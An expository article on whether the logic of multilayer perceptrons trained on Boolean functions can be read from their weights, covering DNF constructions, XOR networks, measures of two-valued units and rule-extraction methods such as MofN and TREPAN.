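# Reading the logic of neural networks that compute Boolean functions: opaque weights, extraction after training, and explicit logic layers

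## Boolean functions and how a multilayer perceptron computes them

A Boolean function takes a fixed number of bits, each 0 or 1, and returns one bit. Any rule that turns a fixed number of yes-or-no facts into a yes-or-no answer is a Boolean function, and engineers build digital electronics out of such functions. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), one of the oldest and most common kinds of neural network, can learn a Boolean function from examples and give the correct output for every possible input. However, it stores what it has learned as a list of real numbers, and a reader cannot tell at a glance from these numbers which logical rule the network follows.

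Researchers have responded in three ways. Some extract or decode a rule from the network after training. Others build the network from logic gates or rules, so the logic is explicit. A few learn a logical circuit first and then compile it into a network. Most of this work uses small networks, where checking every input is feasible.

### One function, many formulas

Take the majority function of three bits, which returns 1 when at least two of x1, x2 and x3 are 1. Its truth table lists every input with its output:

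| x1 | x2 | x3 | majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A truth table for n inputs has 2^n rows. Ten inputs need 1,024 rows and thirty need more than a billion, so for most purposes people write formulas instead.

The smallest piece of a formula is a literal, which is an input variable or its negation: x1, say, or NOT x3. An AND of literals is a term, and an OR of terms is a formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF). Any truth table yields a DNF mechanically. For each row with output 1, write the term that contains every variable, negated where the row has a 0, and join the terms with OR. Majority has four such rows:

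(NOT x1 AND x2 AND x3) OR (x1 AND NOT x2 AND x3) OR (x1 AND x2 AND NOT x3) OR (x1 AND x2 AND x3)

Logicians call these full-length terms minterms; each is true on exactly one row. A shorter DNF has the same truth table:

(x1 AND x2) OR (x1 AND x3) OR (x2 AND x3)

The formula (x1 AND x2) OR (x3 AND (x1 OR x2)) computes the same function, though it is not a DNF. Replacing its inner OR with XOR ("exclusive or"), which returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, also leaves the function unchanged. OR and XOR differ only when both inputs are 1, and in that case x1 AND x2 already makes the output 1. No test of inputs against outputs could therefore distinguish the two formulas, even though they contain different operations.

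A logic gate is a Boolean function of a few inputs that serves as a building block. A two-input gate has four rows in its table, each with output 0 or 1, so there are 2^4 = 16 possible two-input gates. The circuits in *Certifiable Boolean Reasoning Is Universal* (Li, Kratsios and colleagues, 2026) can use all 16. A Boolean circuit is a network of gates without loops, in which a gate's output may go to more than one place. In the XOR version of majority, for example, the XOR can be built as (x1 OR x2) AND NOT (x1 AND x2). The gate for x1 AND x2 then feeds both the XOR and the final OR, whereas a formula would have to include x1 AND x2 twice.

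Now suppose the function takes ten bits but depends only on the same three. Such a function is called a junta. *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (Ghoukasian and Kratsios, 2026) uses the standard definition, in which an input is relevant if flipping it changes the output for at least one setting of the other inputs, and an S-junta has at most S relevant inputs. A learner that finds the three relevant bits has to fill in a table of only eight rows instead of 1,024.

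### Units, weights and thresholds

An MLP passes its inputs through layers of units. Each unit multiplies each value from the previous layer by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed nonlinear function. The usual choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, u), which leaves positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Without a nonlinear function, each output would be just a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, no matter how many layers the network had.

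The layers between input and output are called "hidden" because the training data specify what the output should be but not what those layers should do, according to *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville. This accounts for much of the difficulty of reading a trained network.

An older kind of unit, described by McCulloch and Pitts (1943) in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, is much easier to read. It models a nerve cell as an all-or-none device that fires when enough of its excitatory inputs are active together, unless any inhibitory input is active. Since the cell has only two states, they could write its firing as a logical proposition. This proposition is an OR of ANDs, with one AND for each set of excitatory inputs large enough to reach the threshold, all ANDed with the condition that no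 inhibitory input is active. In a net without loops, substituting these formulas into one another, working back from the output, gives a formula in the input bits alone.

They also proved a converse. Any formula that is false when all its inputs are 0 can be computed by an indefinite number of differently wired nets. The restriction arises because their cells need some excitation to fire. The threshold unit of later textbooks returns 1 if its weighted sum plus bias is at least 0, and returns 0 otherwise. This unit can return 1 even when all its inputs are 0, so it can compute NOT, for example with weight −1 and bias 0.5.

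A single threshold unit with both weights at 1 computes AND when its bias is −1.5 and OR when its bias is −0.5. With three weights of 1 and a bias of −1.5, it computes the majority function above. No single unit can compute XOR. The course slides *Limitations & Breakthroughs* prove this row by row, using four inequalities in the weights w1 and w2 and the bias b.

- Input (0, 0) must give 0, so b < 0.
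- Input (0, 1) must give 1, so w2 + b ≥ 0.
- Input (1, 0) must give 1, so w1 + b ≥ 0.
- Input (1, 1) must give 0, so w1 + w2 + b < 0.

Adding the two middle lines gives w1 + w2 + 2b ≥ 0, so w1 + w2 + b ≥ −b. Since b is negative, −b is positive, which contradicts the last line. Informally, increasing x2 has to raise the output when x1 is 0 and lower it when x1 is 1, but x2 has only one weight, which can't do both.

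### XOR with two ReLU units

A hidden layer removes the obstacle. Let s = x1 + x2 and take two hidden units, ReLU(s) and ReLU(s − 1). The output is

ReLU(s) − 2·ReLU(s − 1).

| x1 | x2 | s | ReLU(s) | ReLU(s − 1) | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

*Deep Feedforward Networks* uses this network as its introductory example. The hidden layer maps (0, 1) and (1, 0) to the same pair of values, and a weighted sum of the hidden values can then compute the output.

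The network's logic can be read with some effort. On bits, ReLU(s − 1) is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so it computes AND, while ReLU(s) counts the inputs that are 1. The output is the count minus twice the AND. This arithmetic gives XOR correctly, but it is not quite a logical formula because a count of 0, 1 or 2 is not a truth value. Units that take more than two values are common in trained networks.

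### From any truth table to a network

The DNF of any Boolean function translates into a network with one hidden ReLU unit per term. Each unit has weight +1 for a plain variable, −1 for a negated one, and 0 for a variable that the term leaves out. Its bias is 1 minus the number of plain variables. If every literal in the term is true, the sum is 1. Each false literal subtracts 1, so if any literal is false, the sum is 0 or less and ReLU returns 0. For example, the unit for x1 AND x2 AND NOT x3 is ReLU(x1 + x2 − x3 − 1).

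If the terms are minterms, at most one of them is true on any input, so the output layer can just add the hidden units' outputs. The terms of a shorter DNF can overlap. For example, all three terms of the short majority formula are true on input (1, 1, 1), which gives a sum of 3, so the output has to be a threshold unit that returns 1 for any sum of at least 1. In both cases the network has two layers, one hidden and one output, with one hidden unit for each term of the formula.

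The recipe can use far more hidden units than necessary. Parity, which returns 1 when the number of ones is odd, changes whenever any single bit flips, so every term of its DNF must include every variable. Each true row therefore needs its own minterm, which takes 512 hidden units for ten bits. But ten units are enough if the XOR pattern is extended to ReLU(s) − 2·ReLU(s − 1) + 2·ReLU(s − 2) and so on, where s is the sum of all ten bits. Majority of three needs four units by the minterm recipe, but only two when computed as ReLU(s − 1) − ReLU(s − 2), with s = x1 + x2 + x3. Here ReLU(s − 2) is the recipe's unit for x1 AND x2 AND x3, but ReLU(s − 1) can be 0, 1 or 2, so it doesn't correspond to a term of any DNF.

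### What training finds

All of these are existence results, in which someone who already knows the truth table chooses the weights by hand. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them step by step to reduce the error on examples, a procedure called gradient descent. The DNF recipe does not imply that training will find the recipe's network or any other correct one.

In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) trained 1,000 networks on XOR, each with two hidden ReLU units, which is as many as the function needs. Only 49.1% found a correct boundary between the two classes. The figure rose to 78.3% with four units and 98.5% with ten. They then cut trained ten-unit networks down to two hidden units, reset those units to their original starting weights and trained them again. This time 82.4% of the two-unit networks succeeded, so much of the earlier failure rate was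 due to unlucky starting weights.

*Why do Larger Models Generalize Better* (2018) proves that a small XOR network can fail to learn the function because of its random starting weights. Each of the four inputs needs, at the start, at least one active unit that pushes the output in the right direction. Random weights meet this condition for all four inputs with probability one quarter. If any input lacks such a unit, gradient descent never corrects the output for that input, and training ends in a local minimum, where no small change of the weights reduces the error.

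The runs that succeed do not agree on a method either. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, trained 1,000 two-unit ReLU networks on XOR, with inputs coded as −1 and +1, and kept the 296 whose final loss fell below a very strict limit. (Some of the rest may well have classified all four inputs correctly.) After setting aside differences that come only from rescaling a unit or swapping the two, they found six types of solution. Translated back into bits, the types are easy to describe:

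- In 88 networks one unit detects "both" and the other detects "neither", and the output is 1 when both units are silent.
- In 83 networks the units are ReLU(x1 − x2) and ReLU(x2 − x1), which is exactly the DNF recipe applied to XOR.
- In 34 networks the solution is the hand-built one above, a count minus twice an AND.
- The other 91 networks, which make up three types, use that same count with one or both inputs negated.

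Training found the DNF network in 28% of the runs that converged and the textbook network in about 11%. Only the random starting weights differed between runs. Theiss and colleagues do not claim that their six types are exhaustive, since another optimiser or range of starting weights might produce more. Such variety also occurs when the hidden units use a smooth, S-shaped sigmoid instead of ReLU. *Dissecting a Small Artificial Neural Network* (2025) lists several different sets of optimal weights for an XOR network with two sigmoid hidden units and notes that others exist.

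### Three meanings of "readable"

People can mean different things when they say a network's logic is readable, and evidence for one claim may not support another.

The weakest claim is that a formula agrees with the network on every input. For a network with one output bit, such a formula always exists, because one can run all 2^n inputs, write down the truth table, and read off the DNF. This is trivial for three bits but already laborious for thirty. Agreement concerns only the function the network computes, so this method gives all six types of XOR network the same formula, whatever their hidden units do.

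A stronger claim is that parts of the formula correspond to parts of the network. For the formula (x1 AND NOT x2) OR (x2 AND NOT x1), this is true of the 83 networks that follow the DNF recipe, because each hidden unit computes one of its terms. It is false of the hand-built network, where the formula is just as correct but neither hidden unit computes either term. The parts of the network need not be single units. Ghoukasian and Kratsios learn a circuit, compile it into a ReLU network, and provide a certificate, which is a proof that particular units or small groups of units compute AND, OR or XOR exactly. They state that an individual unit need not mean anything by itself.

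The third claim is that a person can understand the formula and use it, for instance to predict an output or spot a mistake. A formula can agree with the network and match its parts yet still be hard to understand. The DNF network for ten-bit parity satisfies both conditions perfectly, but its formula has 512 terms of ten literals each. Few readers would notice that it is true exactly when an odd number of inputs are 1.

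The choice of gates may matter as well as the length. Ghoukasian and Kratsios keep to AND, OR and XOR partly on psychological grounds. They argue that AND is basic to ordinary reasoning and that everyday English often uses "or" in the exclusive sense. They leave out majority gates because people check statements with "more than half" more slowly and less accurately than statements with "all" or "some". The studies behind this argument are about language, and their participants did not read circuits. For the three-bit function at the start of this section, leaving out majority gates would mean replacing "at least two of the three" with a formula of several ANDs and ORs, and it is not obvious that most readers would find that easier.

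## The view that trained weights do not show the logic

A two-unit XOR network is easy to work out by hand because its truth table has only four rows, but larger networks are harder to work out. Li and colleagues trained MLPs on a collection of Boolean functions and counted how many hidden units behave like truth values. They took the low number as grounds to doubt that such networks reason. Their count is the most direct evidence for the view that trained weights do not show the logic. The view also rests on some simple facts about ReLU units and weighted sums, and the count is hard to judge without them.

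The DNF recipe showed that networks have the capacity for legible logic, and a legible network can sometimes be smaller than the one that recipe produces. *Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning* (2025) starts instead from a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates and replaces each gate with a small ReLU network. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) gives a similar conversion that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the circuit's size. In that construction, every unit outputs only 0 or 1 when the inputs are bits. So any function with a small circuit also has a reasonably small MLP made of legible gates. But nothing steers training toward that MLP, because the data specify only the output.

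The 2020 paper uses the same conversion to show that a question that is hard to answer about circuits is also hard to answer about MLPs, because an MLP can imitate any circuit. For example, nobody knows a polynomial-time method for deciding whether a circuit's output is ever 1, which is the satisfiability problem. This difficulty applies equally to explicit circuits, so it is not a reason to prefer gates to weights. The causes below are specific to weights.

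### More levels than logic has

One unit of the hand-built XOR network takes three values, not the two of a Boolean variable. A unit that computes ReLU(x1 + 2·x2 + 4·x3) takes even more, with a different value for each of the eight settings of its three inputs. Later layers can compute any function of the three bits from that single number. A reader who records only whether the unit is on or off will see an OR gate and miss the distinctions that the later layers use.

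Random weights usually produce extra levels. Li and colleagues prove this for a ReLU unit with zero bias whose weights are drawn independently from a continuous distribution symmetric about zero. When one input is 1 and the rest are 0, the unit outputs that input's weight if the weight is positive, and 0 otherwise. Two positive weights and one negative weight therefore produce three different outputs. With n inputs, the unit has at least three different outputs with probability at least 1 − (n + 2)/2^n, which is 98.8% for ten inputs but only 37.5% for three.

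A short argument shows which first-layer ReLU units take at most two values. At the input that gives a unit its largest weighted sum, flipping any bit with a non-zero weight lowers the sum. If every such flip takes the output to zero, the unit is on for only one setting of the bits it uses, so it computes an AND of literals, like a unit in the DNF recipe. If some flip leaves the output positive, the unit must depend on that bit alone, because also flipping a second bit that it used would produce a third value. A first-layer ReLU unit with at most two values is therefore either a constant or a single term (or an OR of literals, if one swaps the two truth values).

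This is a demanding condition. ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) computes AND and has two output levels. With a leftover weight of 0.01 on an irrelevant third input, the unit has four (0, 0.01, 1 and 1.01), though most people would still call it an AND gate with a little noise. Such noise is likely because gradient descent seldom leaves a weight at exactly zero.

### One unit, thousands of terms

Old-style threshold units avoid the problem of levels because they return only 0 or 1, but a single weighted sum can encode a lot of logic. A unit with five weights of 1 and a bias of −2.5 computes "at least 3 of 5". Its shortest DNF has 10 terms, one for each choice of three inputs. A unit with twenty weights of 1 and a bias of −9.5 computes "at least 10 of 20", and its shortest DNF has 184,756 terms.

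No DNF for this function can use fewer terms. Any term that is true on a row with exactly ten ones must contain all ten of those variables without negation. If it left one out, it would still be true after that variable changed to 0, but the row would then have nine ones and should give 0. Two different rows with ten ones cannot share a term, because it would have to contain at least eleven variables without negation and would therefore be false on both rows. So each of the 184,756 rows with exactly ten ones needs its own term.

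The large size comes from the DNF format rather than the function, which can be stated briefly in English as "at least 10 of 20". Gurumukhani, Kleber and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Complexity of Majority in Depth-Three Circuits with Bottom Fan-in Three*, note that the smallest circuit for majority on n bits, using two-input gates and any number of layers, has between about 2.5n and 4.5n gates. That suggests roughly 50 to 90 gates for twenty inputs, though the bounds leave out smaller terms that matter at this size. Adding even one layer to the DNF format makes the size grow exponentially in √n instead of n.

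A threshold unit's rule is easy to read when its weights are equal, but trained weights rarely are. Consider a unit with weights 1.37, 0.82, 0.94 and 0.51 and a bias of −1.75. It returns 1 when x1 and any other input are 1, or when x2 and x3 are both 1. Raising the first weight to 1.70 doesn't change the output for any input. Lowering the second to 0.80 does change the rule, because x2 and x3 together then reach only 1.74, just below the threshold of 1.75. The size of a change in the weights is therefore a poor guide to whether the logic has changed. In general, one has to compare the sums of different subsets of weights with the threshold, and twenty inputs have more than a million subsets. An MLP with several layers is even harder to read, because the inputs to its later sums are themselves real numbers that can take many values.

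### Different weights, same function

Two networks can also have quite different weights and compute the same thing. Theiss and colleagues write out the two standard reasons. Reordering the units of a hidden layer, along with their weights, leaves the sum in the next layer unchanged, and ten units have 3,628,800 possible orders. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number, also changes nothing. The hand-built XOR network, ReLU(x1 + x2) − 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), can therefore turn into

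0.2·ReLU(5·x1 + 5·x2) − 20·ReLU(0.1·x1 + 0.1·x2 − 0.1).

A reader who judged importance by the size of incoming weights would now dismiss the second unit, but the network does not compute XOR without it. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) points out that reordering units preserves the network's function for any nonlinearity, but continuous rescaling does not preserve it for sigmoid and tanh, the common S-shaped nonlinearities.

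This is the weakest cause of opacity, because a reader can undo it by rescaling every unit to a standard size and sorting the units before comparing networks. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) shows that it is often possible, in theory and in practice, to reconstruct a ReLU network except for the order and scale of its units. The exceptions are networks with additional symmetries, which fill a region of non-zero volume in the space of weights. According to *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023), networks without additional symmetries also fill such a region, at least in some architectures, and nobody knows how common each kind is.

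These results, however, treat two networks as the same only if they agree on all real-valued inputs. Agreement on bits is a much looser requirement. At the point (0.5, 0.5), the hand-built XOR network outputs 1, while the DNF network ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1) outputs 0. Sorting and rescaling therefore cannot turn one into the other, yet they agree on all four rows of the truth table. This second kind of variety, in which the weights differ because the networks compute the same Boolean function in different ways, is the serious obstacle.

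### Counting two-valued units

Li and colleagues address the problem of levels with a measurable property, Boolean neuronal representability (BNR). A unit has BNR if it takes at most two distinct values over all Boolean inputs. The values need not be 0 and 1, so a unit that outputs either 0 or 3.7 qualifies. Every unit in a circuit of logic gates has BNR by construction, as does every McCulloch–Pitts threshold unit.

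Two tests check whether a unit takes at most two values, allowing for the small errors in how computers store real numbers. Both use the unit's values across the whole truth table. The exact test rounds the values to six decimal places and passes the unit if at most two different numbers remain. The tolerant test sorts the values, splits them at the median and takes the median of each half as a centre. The unit passes if every value lies within 0.001 of one of the two centres.

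A program generated the Boolean functions as formulas, mostly ORs of ANDs with some larger building blocks. Each network trained on all 2^n rows of its truth table, so the experiment measures fitting, not generalisation. The comparison model is a trainable circuit in which every unit is a two-input gate. Li and colleagues matched MLPs to it in three ways. The first gave the MLP the same width and depth. The second chose the width so that the MLP had no more trainable parameters than the circuit model. The third raised that limit by also counting the circuit model's fixed gate components. The table gives averages over five random seeds, and its last two columns use the tolerant test. Exact match is the share of trained models that get every row right.

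| Matching | Average MLP parameters | Exact match | Two-valued units, first layer | Two-valued units, average over hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width and depth | 368 | 98.7% | 11.5% | 20.9% |
| Trainable parameters | 683 | 99.2% | 10.7% | 19.9% |
| Trainable parameters plus fixed gates | 1,154 | 99.9% | 10.5% | 19.6% |

The MLPs almost always learn the function, slightly more often than the circuit model does, and most of their units have more than two levels. Tripling the network's size barely changes these figures. The exact test gives nearly the same results as the tolerant one.

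Their abstract and introduction give figures for these results that seem to conflict. The abstract gives the share of two-valued hidden units as about 10%, which is the figure for the first hidden layer alone. The introduction gives the share of neurons that compute no Boolean gate as roughly 80%, which is 100% minus the average share of two-valued units across all hidden layers, 20%. For hidden units in general, 20% is the better figure. The introduction's wording is also too strong, because a unit with three levels, though not a gate as it stands, may still have exactly the on-off pattern of one.

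It is hard to judge how low 11% is, because Li and colleagues do not state how many input bits the functions have. With ten bits, 11% would be far above what random weights produce, but with three it could well be below. Two-valued units were much more common in the small XOR networks of Theiss and colleagues. In 171 of the 296 networks they kept, the "both" and "neither" networks and the DNF networks, both hidden units are two-valued. Those networks are a favourable case, since they had only two inputs, no spare units and a very strict limit on the final loss, but they do show that gradient descent can produce two-valued units without special encouragement.

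The 11% may also include units that compute nothing, because "at most two values" includes one value. A dead unit, which outputs 0 on every input, passes both tests. Li and colleagues do not separate constant units from the rest, but a quirk of the tolerant test gives a clue. Suppose a unit computes an AND of three literals, so it is on for one eighth of the rows. After the split at the median, the lower half contains only zeros, and three quarters of the upper half is also zeros. Both centres are then 0, far from the "on" value, so the test rejects the unit even though it takes exactly two values. The same happens to any unit that is on for less than a quarter of the rows.

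The exact test accepts such units, yet the two tests give almost the same totals. If the code follows the description, few of the two-valued units can therefore be long ANDs. As argued earlier, a two-valued first-layer unit is either a constant or a single term, so most of the 11% would be constants, copies or negations of a single input, or at most ANDs of two literals. This is an inference, not a reported result, and it could fail if units that pass only the tolerant test offset those that pass only the exact test. If it holds, fewer than 11% of first-layer units do any real logic in two values, which strengthens the case for opacity.

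### Matching units to gates

Li and colleagues also ran a less strict probe, which tests whether a unit follows the pattern of some gate, ignoring its exact levels. For each input, the probe converts the unit's value to 1 if it is at least as high as the unit's value on the all-zero input, and to 0 otherwise. For the first layer, it compares the resulting column of bits with every literal and with all 16 two-input gates on every pair of input bits. For later layers, it compares the column with gates applied to pairs of converted units from the previous layer.

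The MLPs look far more logical on this probe, but Li and colleagues report that most of the exact matches are to the constant gate TRUE. Between 46% and 48% of first-layer units match a literal or gate on every row, and the average over hidden layers is between 55% and 57%. Across all units, including those without an exact match, the best candidate agrees with a unit on an average of 94% to 95% of rows. Because so many of the exact matches are to TRUE, Li and colleagues treat BNR as the main measure and the probe as a supplement.

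Much of this excess of TRUE comes from the choice of threshold, which is the unit's output on the all-zero input. For a first-layer unit with bias b, that output is ReLU(b), because the weighted sum is 0. If b is zero or negative, the threshold is 0. A ReLU unit never outputs less than 0, so every input meets the threshold and the probe writes 1 on every row, whatever the unit's weights are. A unit with a positive bias and no negative weights also becomes TRUE, since no input can push its output below the threshold.

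The effect on two-input units is easy to see:

| Unit | Values on 00, 01, 10, 11 | Has BNR? | Probe's result | On-off pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x1 + x2) | 0, 1, 1, 2 | no | TRUE | x1 OR x2 |
| ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) | 0, 0, 0, 1 | yes | TRUE | x1 AND x2 |
| ReLU(x1 − x2) | 0, 0, 1, 0 | yes | TRUE | x1 AND NOT x2 |
| ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) | 1, 0, 0, 0 | yes | NOT x1 AND NOT x2 | NOT x1 AND NOT x2 |
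| ReLU(−x1 − x2) | 0, 0, 0, 0 | yes | TRUE | FALSE |

The probe replaces an OR, two different ANDs and a dead unit with the same constant, which is the opposite of the dead unit's actual value. In the DNF recipe, a term with at least one plain variable always has a bias of zero or less, so the probe would replace nearly every unit of a network built to be readable with a constant. If biases are negative about as often as they are positive, the probe would label roughly half of all first-layer units TRUE from this effect alone. That is close to the 46% to 48% in the results, though Li and colleagues do not report the biases.

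Later layers have the same fault, because any ReLU unit that is off for the all-zero input becomes TRUE. They are also more prone to chance matches. A layer of ten units has 45 pairs, each with 16 possible gates, and some of those combinations will happen to match a column of a small truth table. Because of these matches, and because the threshold hides many gates that are present, the probe's figures are weak evidence either way about whether MLPs contain gates.

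Recording whether each unit is on or off would avoid the problem with TRUE, and it fully explains the logic of the hand-built XOR network. The first unit becomes OR, the second becomes AND, and the output is 1 exactly when the OR is true and the AND is false. The network's arithmetic is easy to follow, but the network still fails BNR because its first unit counts to 2. Ghoukasian and Kratsios use counting units of this kind to build the OR and XOR modules of their certified networks. BNR also examines one unit at a time, so it would miss a truth value that several units represent jointly.

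Passing BNR does not guarantee that a unit's logic is easy to read. A network of threshold units scores 100% however arbitrary its weights are. The unit with weights 1.37, 0.82, 0.94 and 0.51 passes, and so would a unit with twenty unequal weights whose shortest DNF has many thousands of terms. A low BNR in a trained MLP does show that one cannot treat most of its units as truth values without first choosing a threshold or combining units. Counting levels does not show whether a sensible threshold or combination exists.

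## The view that rules can be extracted after training

A set of rules may still describe a network faithfully even if few of its units are two-valued. A researcher can choose a threshold for each unit, or ignore the units and describe only how the network's outputs depend on its inputs. Researchers have tried both approaches since the late 1980s. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviews 89 papers on such methods. The earliest dates from 1988, and many more followed in the 1990s. Most of the methods suit only networks with few layers.

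Decompositional methods derive a rule for each hidden and output unit, then combine these rules. Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box and fit rules to its inputs and outputs. Both are usually judged by fidelity, the share of inputs on which the rules and the network agree. Accuracy is the share on which the rules are correct. Rules that correct some of the network's mistakes gain accuracy but lose fidelity.

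### From the weights of one unit to a rule

Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, assume that every unit's output is close to 0 or 1, so each incoming link carries either its full weight or nothing. Finding a unit's rule then means searching for sets of inputs that push the weighted sum past the threshold regardless of the other inputs.

Take a unit with weights of 2 on x1, x2 and x3, a weight of −2 on x4, and a bias of −3. It is on when its weighted inputs add up to at least 3. With x1 and x2 on, the sum is 4, but x4 could lower it to 2, so this pair is enough only when x4 is 0. With x1, x2 and x3 all on, the sum is 6, and x4 can lower it only to 4. The search finds four sufficient sets:

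- x1 AND x2 AND NOT x4
- x1 AND x3 AND NOT x4
- x2 AND x3 AND NOT x4
- x1 AND x2 AND x3

The four rules joined by OR form a correct DNF for the unit. Towell and Shavlik, whose example has this pattern of weights, noticed that each rule requires three of the same four conditions. The single rule "3 of {x1, x2, x3, NOT x4}" can therefore replace all four.

An M-of-N rule is true when at least M of its N conditions are true. AND is the case where M equals N, and OR is the case where M is 1. Such a rule is a threshold unit with equal weights.

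Trained weights are rarely equal, so Towell and Shavlik's MofN algorithm groups links with similar weights and gives every link in a group the group's average weight. It then deletes any group that cannot affect whether the sum passes the threshold, and any group that makes no difference on the training examples. A short round of further training adjusts the biases to compensate for these changes. Finally, the algorithm writes out a rule for each unit and simplifies it where possible.

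Their worked example has seven links, four with weight 1.1 and three with weight 6.1. Two heavy links give 12.2, while one heavy link plus all four light ones gives 10.5. If the threshold lies between these figures, the light links never change the outcome, and the rule is "2 of the 3 heavy inputs".

Other units simplify less well. One extracted rule is true when 5.1 times the number of true conditions in one group, plus 3.5 times the number in another, exceeds 10. The algorithm rewrites this as three M-of-N rules. When a unit would need more than five such rules, the algorithm keeps the weighted sum, which is simpler than the original unit but isn't a logical formula.

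Towell and Shavlik tested the method on two problems about DNA: recognising promoters, the short sequences that start the expression of a gene, and finding splice junctions, the boundaries of the segments that cells cut out. The MofN rules agreed with the networks on 99% of the promoter training examples and 93% of the splice-junction ones. A plain search for sufficient subsets managed 87% and 86%, with more than 300 rules for each problem. (The 99% is slightly too high to fit their own breakdown, which gives 98% agreement where the network is right and 10% where it is wrong.)

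The MofN rules reproduced only 31% of the splice-junction network's mistakes, a less encouraging result than the totals. This makes the rules a poor tool for finding the network's errors.

The networks were also unusually well suited to rule extraction. Towell and Shavlik built each one from rules in the biological literature, using units to represent the concepts in those rules, and then trained it. They assumed that training would leave the units' meanings largely intact, and reported that it usually did. In an MLP that starts from random weights, the units have no such meanings before training.

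### Trees from queries

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) presents TREPAN, an algorithm that drops all assumptions about the network's units. TREPAN builds a decision tree, in which each test sends an input down one branch or another until the input reaches an answer. Because the network can label any input, TREPAN can generate as many examples as it needs.

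To choose a test for a point in the tree, TREPAN gathers at least 1,000 inputs that reach that point, creating random ones when there is too little training data. It finds the single-feature test that best separates the network's outputs, then tries to improve it by adding conditions to make an M-of-N test. It next expands the branch where a new test could most increase fidelity, based on how many inputs reach the branch and how often the tree's output differs from the network's there. Craven and Shavlik limited each tree to 15 tests. The table gives their results on held-out data, averaged over several runs.

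| Task | Network accuracy | Tree accuracy | Fidelity | Tests in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 11.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 10.0 |
| Congressional voting | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 11.2 |

On all four tasks, the extracted trees were more accurate than trees that a standard algorithm, C4.5, learned directly from the data. For heart disease, the gap was nearly 11 percentage points. However, the promoter tree classified about one sequence in seven differently from its network.

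This kind of search fails on ten-bit parity. On random inputs, any test that leaves out even one bit gives branches in which half the answers are 1 and half are 0, so the search has nothing to guide it until a test includes all ten bits. A compact tree can compute parity by testing whether at least one bit is on, then at least two, and so on up to ten. But TREPAN cannot build that tree because it does not allow tests of this kind to reuse a feature along the same path.

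Al Iqbal (2011), in *Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks*, asks why anyone should train a tree on the answers of an imperfect network when the original data are available. The comparison with C4.5 is a partial answer, at least for those four tasks. Al Iqbal's own hybrid method fits a small tree to each unit, substitutes the rules for lower units into those for higher ones, and passes the result to a program that simplifies logical formulas. Al Iqbal concedes that without the last step the formula would be as hard to understand as the network.

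Researchers still use query-based extraction. In *From MLPs to Logic* (2026), Alsowail, Ho and Mackie fitted a tree to an MLP trained on breast-cancer data and obtained 14 rules with 89% accuracy, against the network's 94%. They raised the rules' accuracy to 92% by removing three, but warn that the extracted rules do not represent the network exactly. Pruning for accuracy may make the rules match the network less closely, since a rule that hurts accuracy may be one that reproduces the network's mistakes.

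### Rules for hidden layers

A tree fitted to a network's inputs and outputs does not describe its hidden units. Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, returned to M-of-N rules to test how well such rules describe hidden units in image classifiers. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across an image in its early layers, and its units take many values.

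For each unit they study, Odense and d'Avila Garcez choose the cut-off that gives the most information about the network's final answer, and count the unit as true above it. They then choose a cut-off for each of the unit's inputs in a similar way, and rank the inputs by the size of their weights. The candidate rules are "M of the top N inputs" for every M and N. A unit with n inputs has roughly n² candidates, far fewer than the number of subsets of its inputs.

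Each candidate's score is its error plus a penalty for complexity. The error is the share of test inputs on which the rule and the unit disagree. Complexity depends on the logarithm of the number of literals in the rule's DNF. A 3-of-4 rule has 12 literals (four terms of three), and a 5-of-13 rule has 6,435.

The four-input unit from the previous section, with weights 1.37, 0.82, 0.94 and 0.51 and a bias of −1.75, shows the trade-off. No M-of-N rule matches it exactly, but "2 of {x1, x2, x3}" is correct on 15 of the 16 rows and fails only when x1 and x4 are on and the others are off.

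In a network trained on pictures of clothing, the best rule for one first-layer unit was 5-of-13, with an error of about 2.5%. A mild penalty on complexity changed it to 3-of-4, with 4.3%, and a heavy penalty to a single input, with 13%. (The paper prints these errors as 0.025%, 0.043% and 0.13%. They are probably fractions with a stray per cent sign, because its text and its table of results differ by the same factor of 100 on similar rules.)

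The hidden layers were often hard to describe. In two networks trained on handwritten digits, the third layer was the hardest, because many of its inputs seemed too weak to include in a rule, yet together they changed the result. The final layer, which scores the possible answers, was much easier. With a mild penalty, its rules reached between 98.7% and 99.9% accuracy on three sets of images. But when the earlier layers had first learned to reproduce their own input, no rule of any complexity described the final layer accurately.

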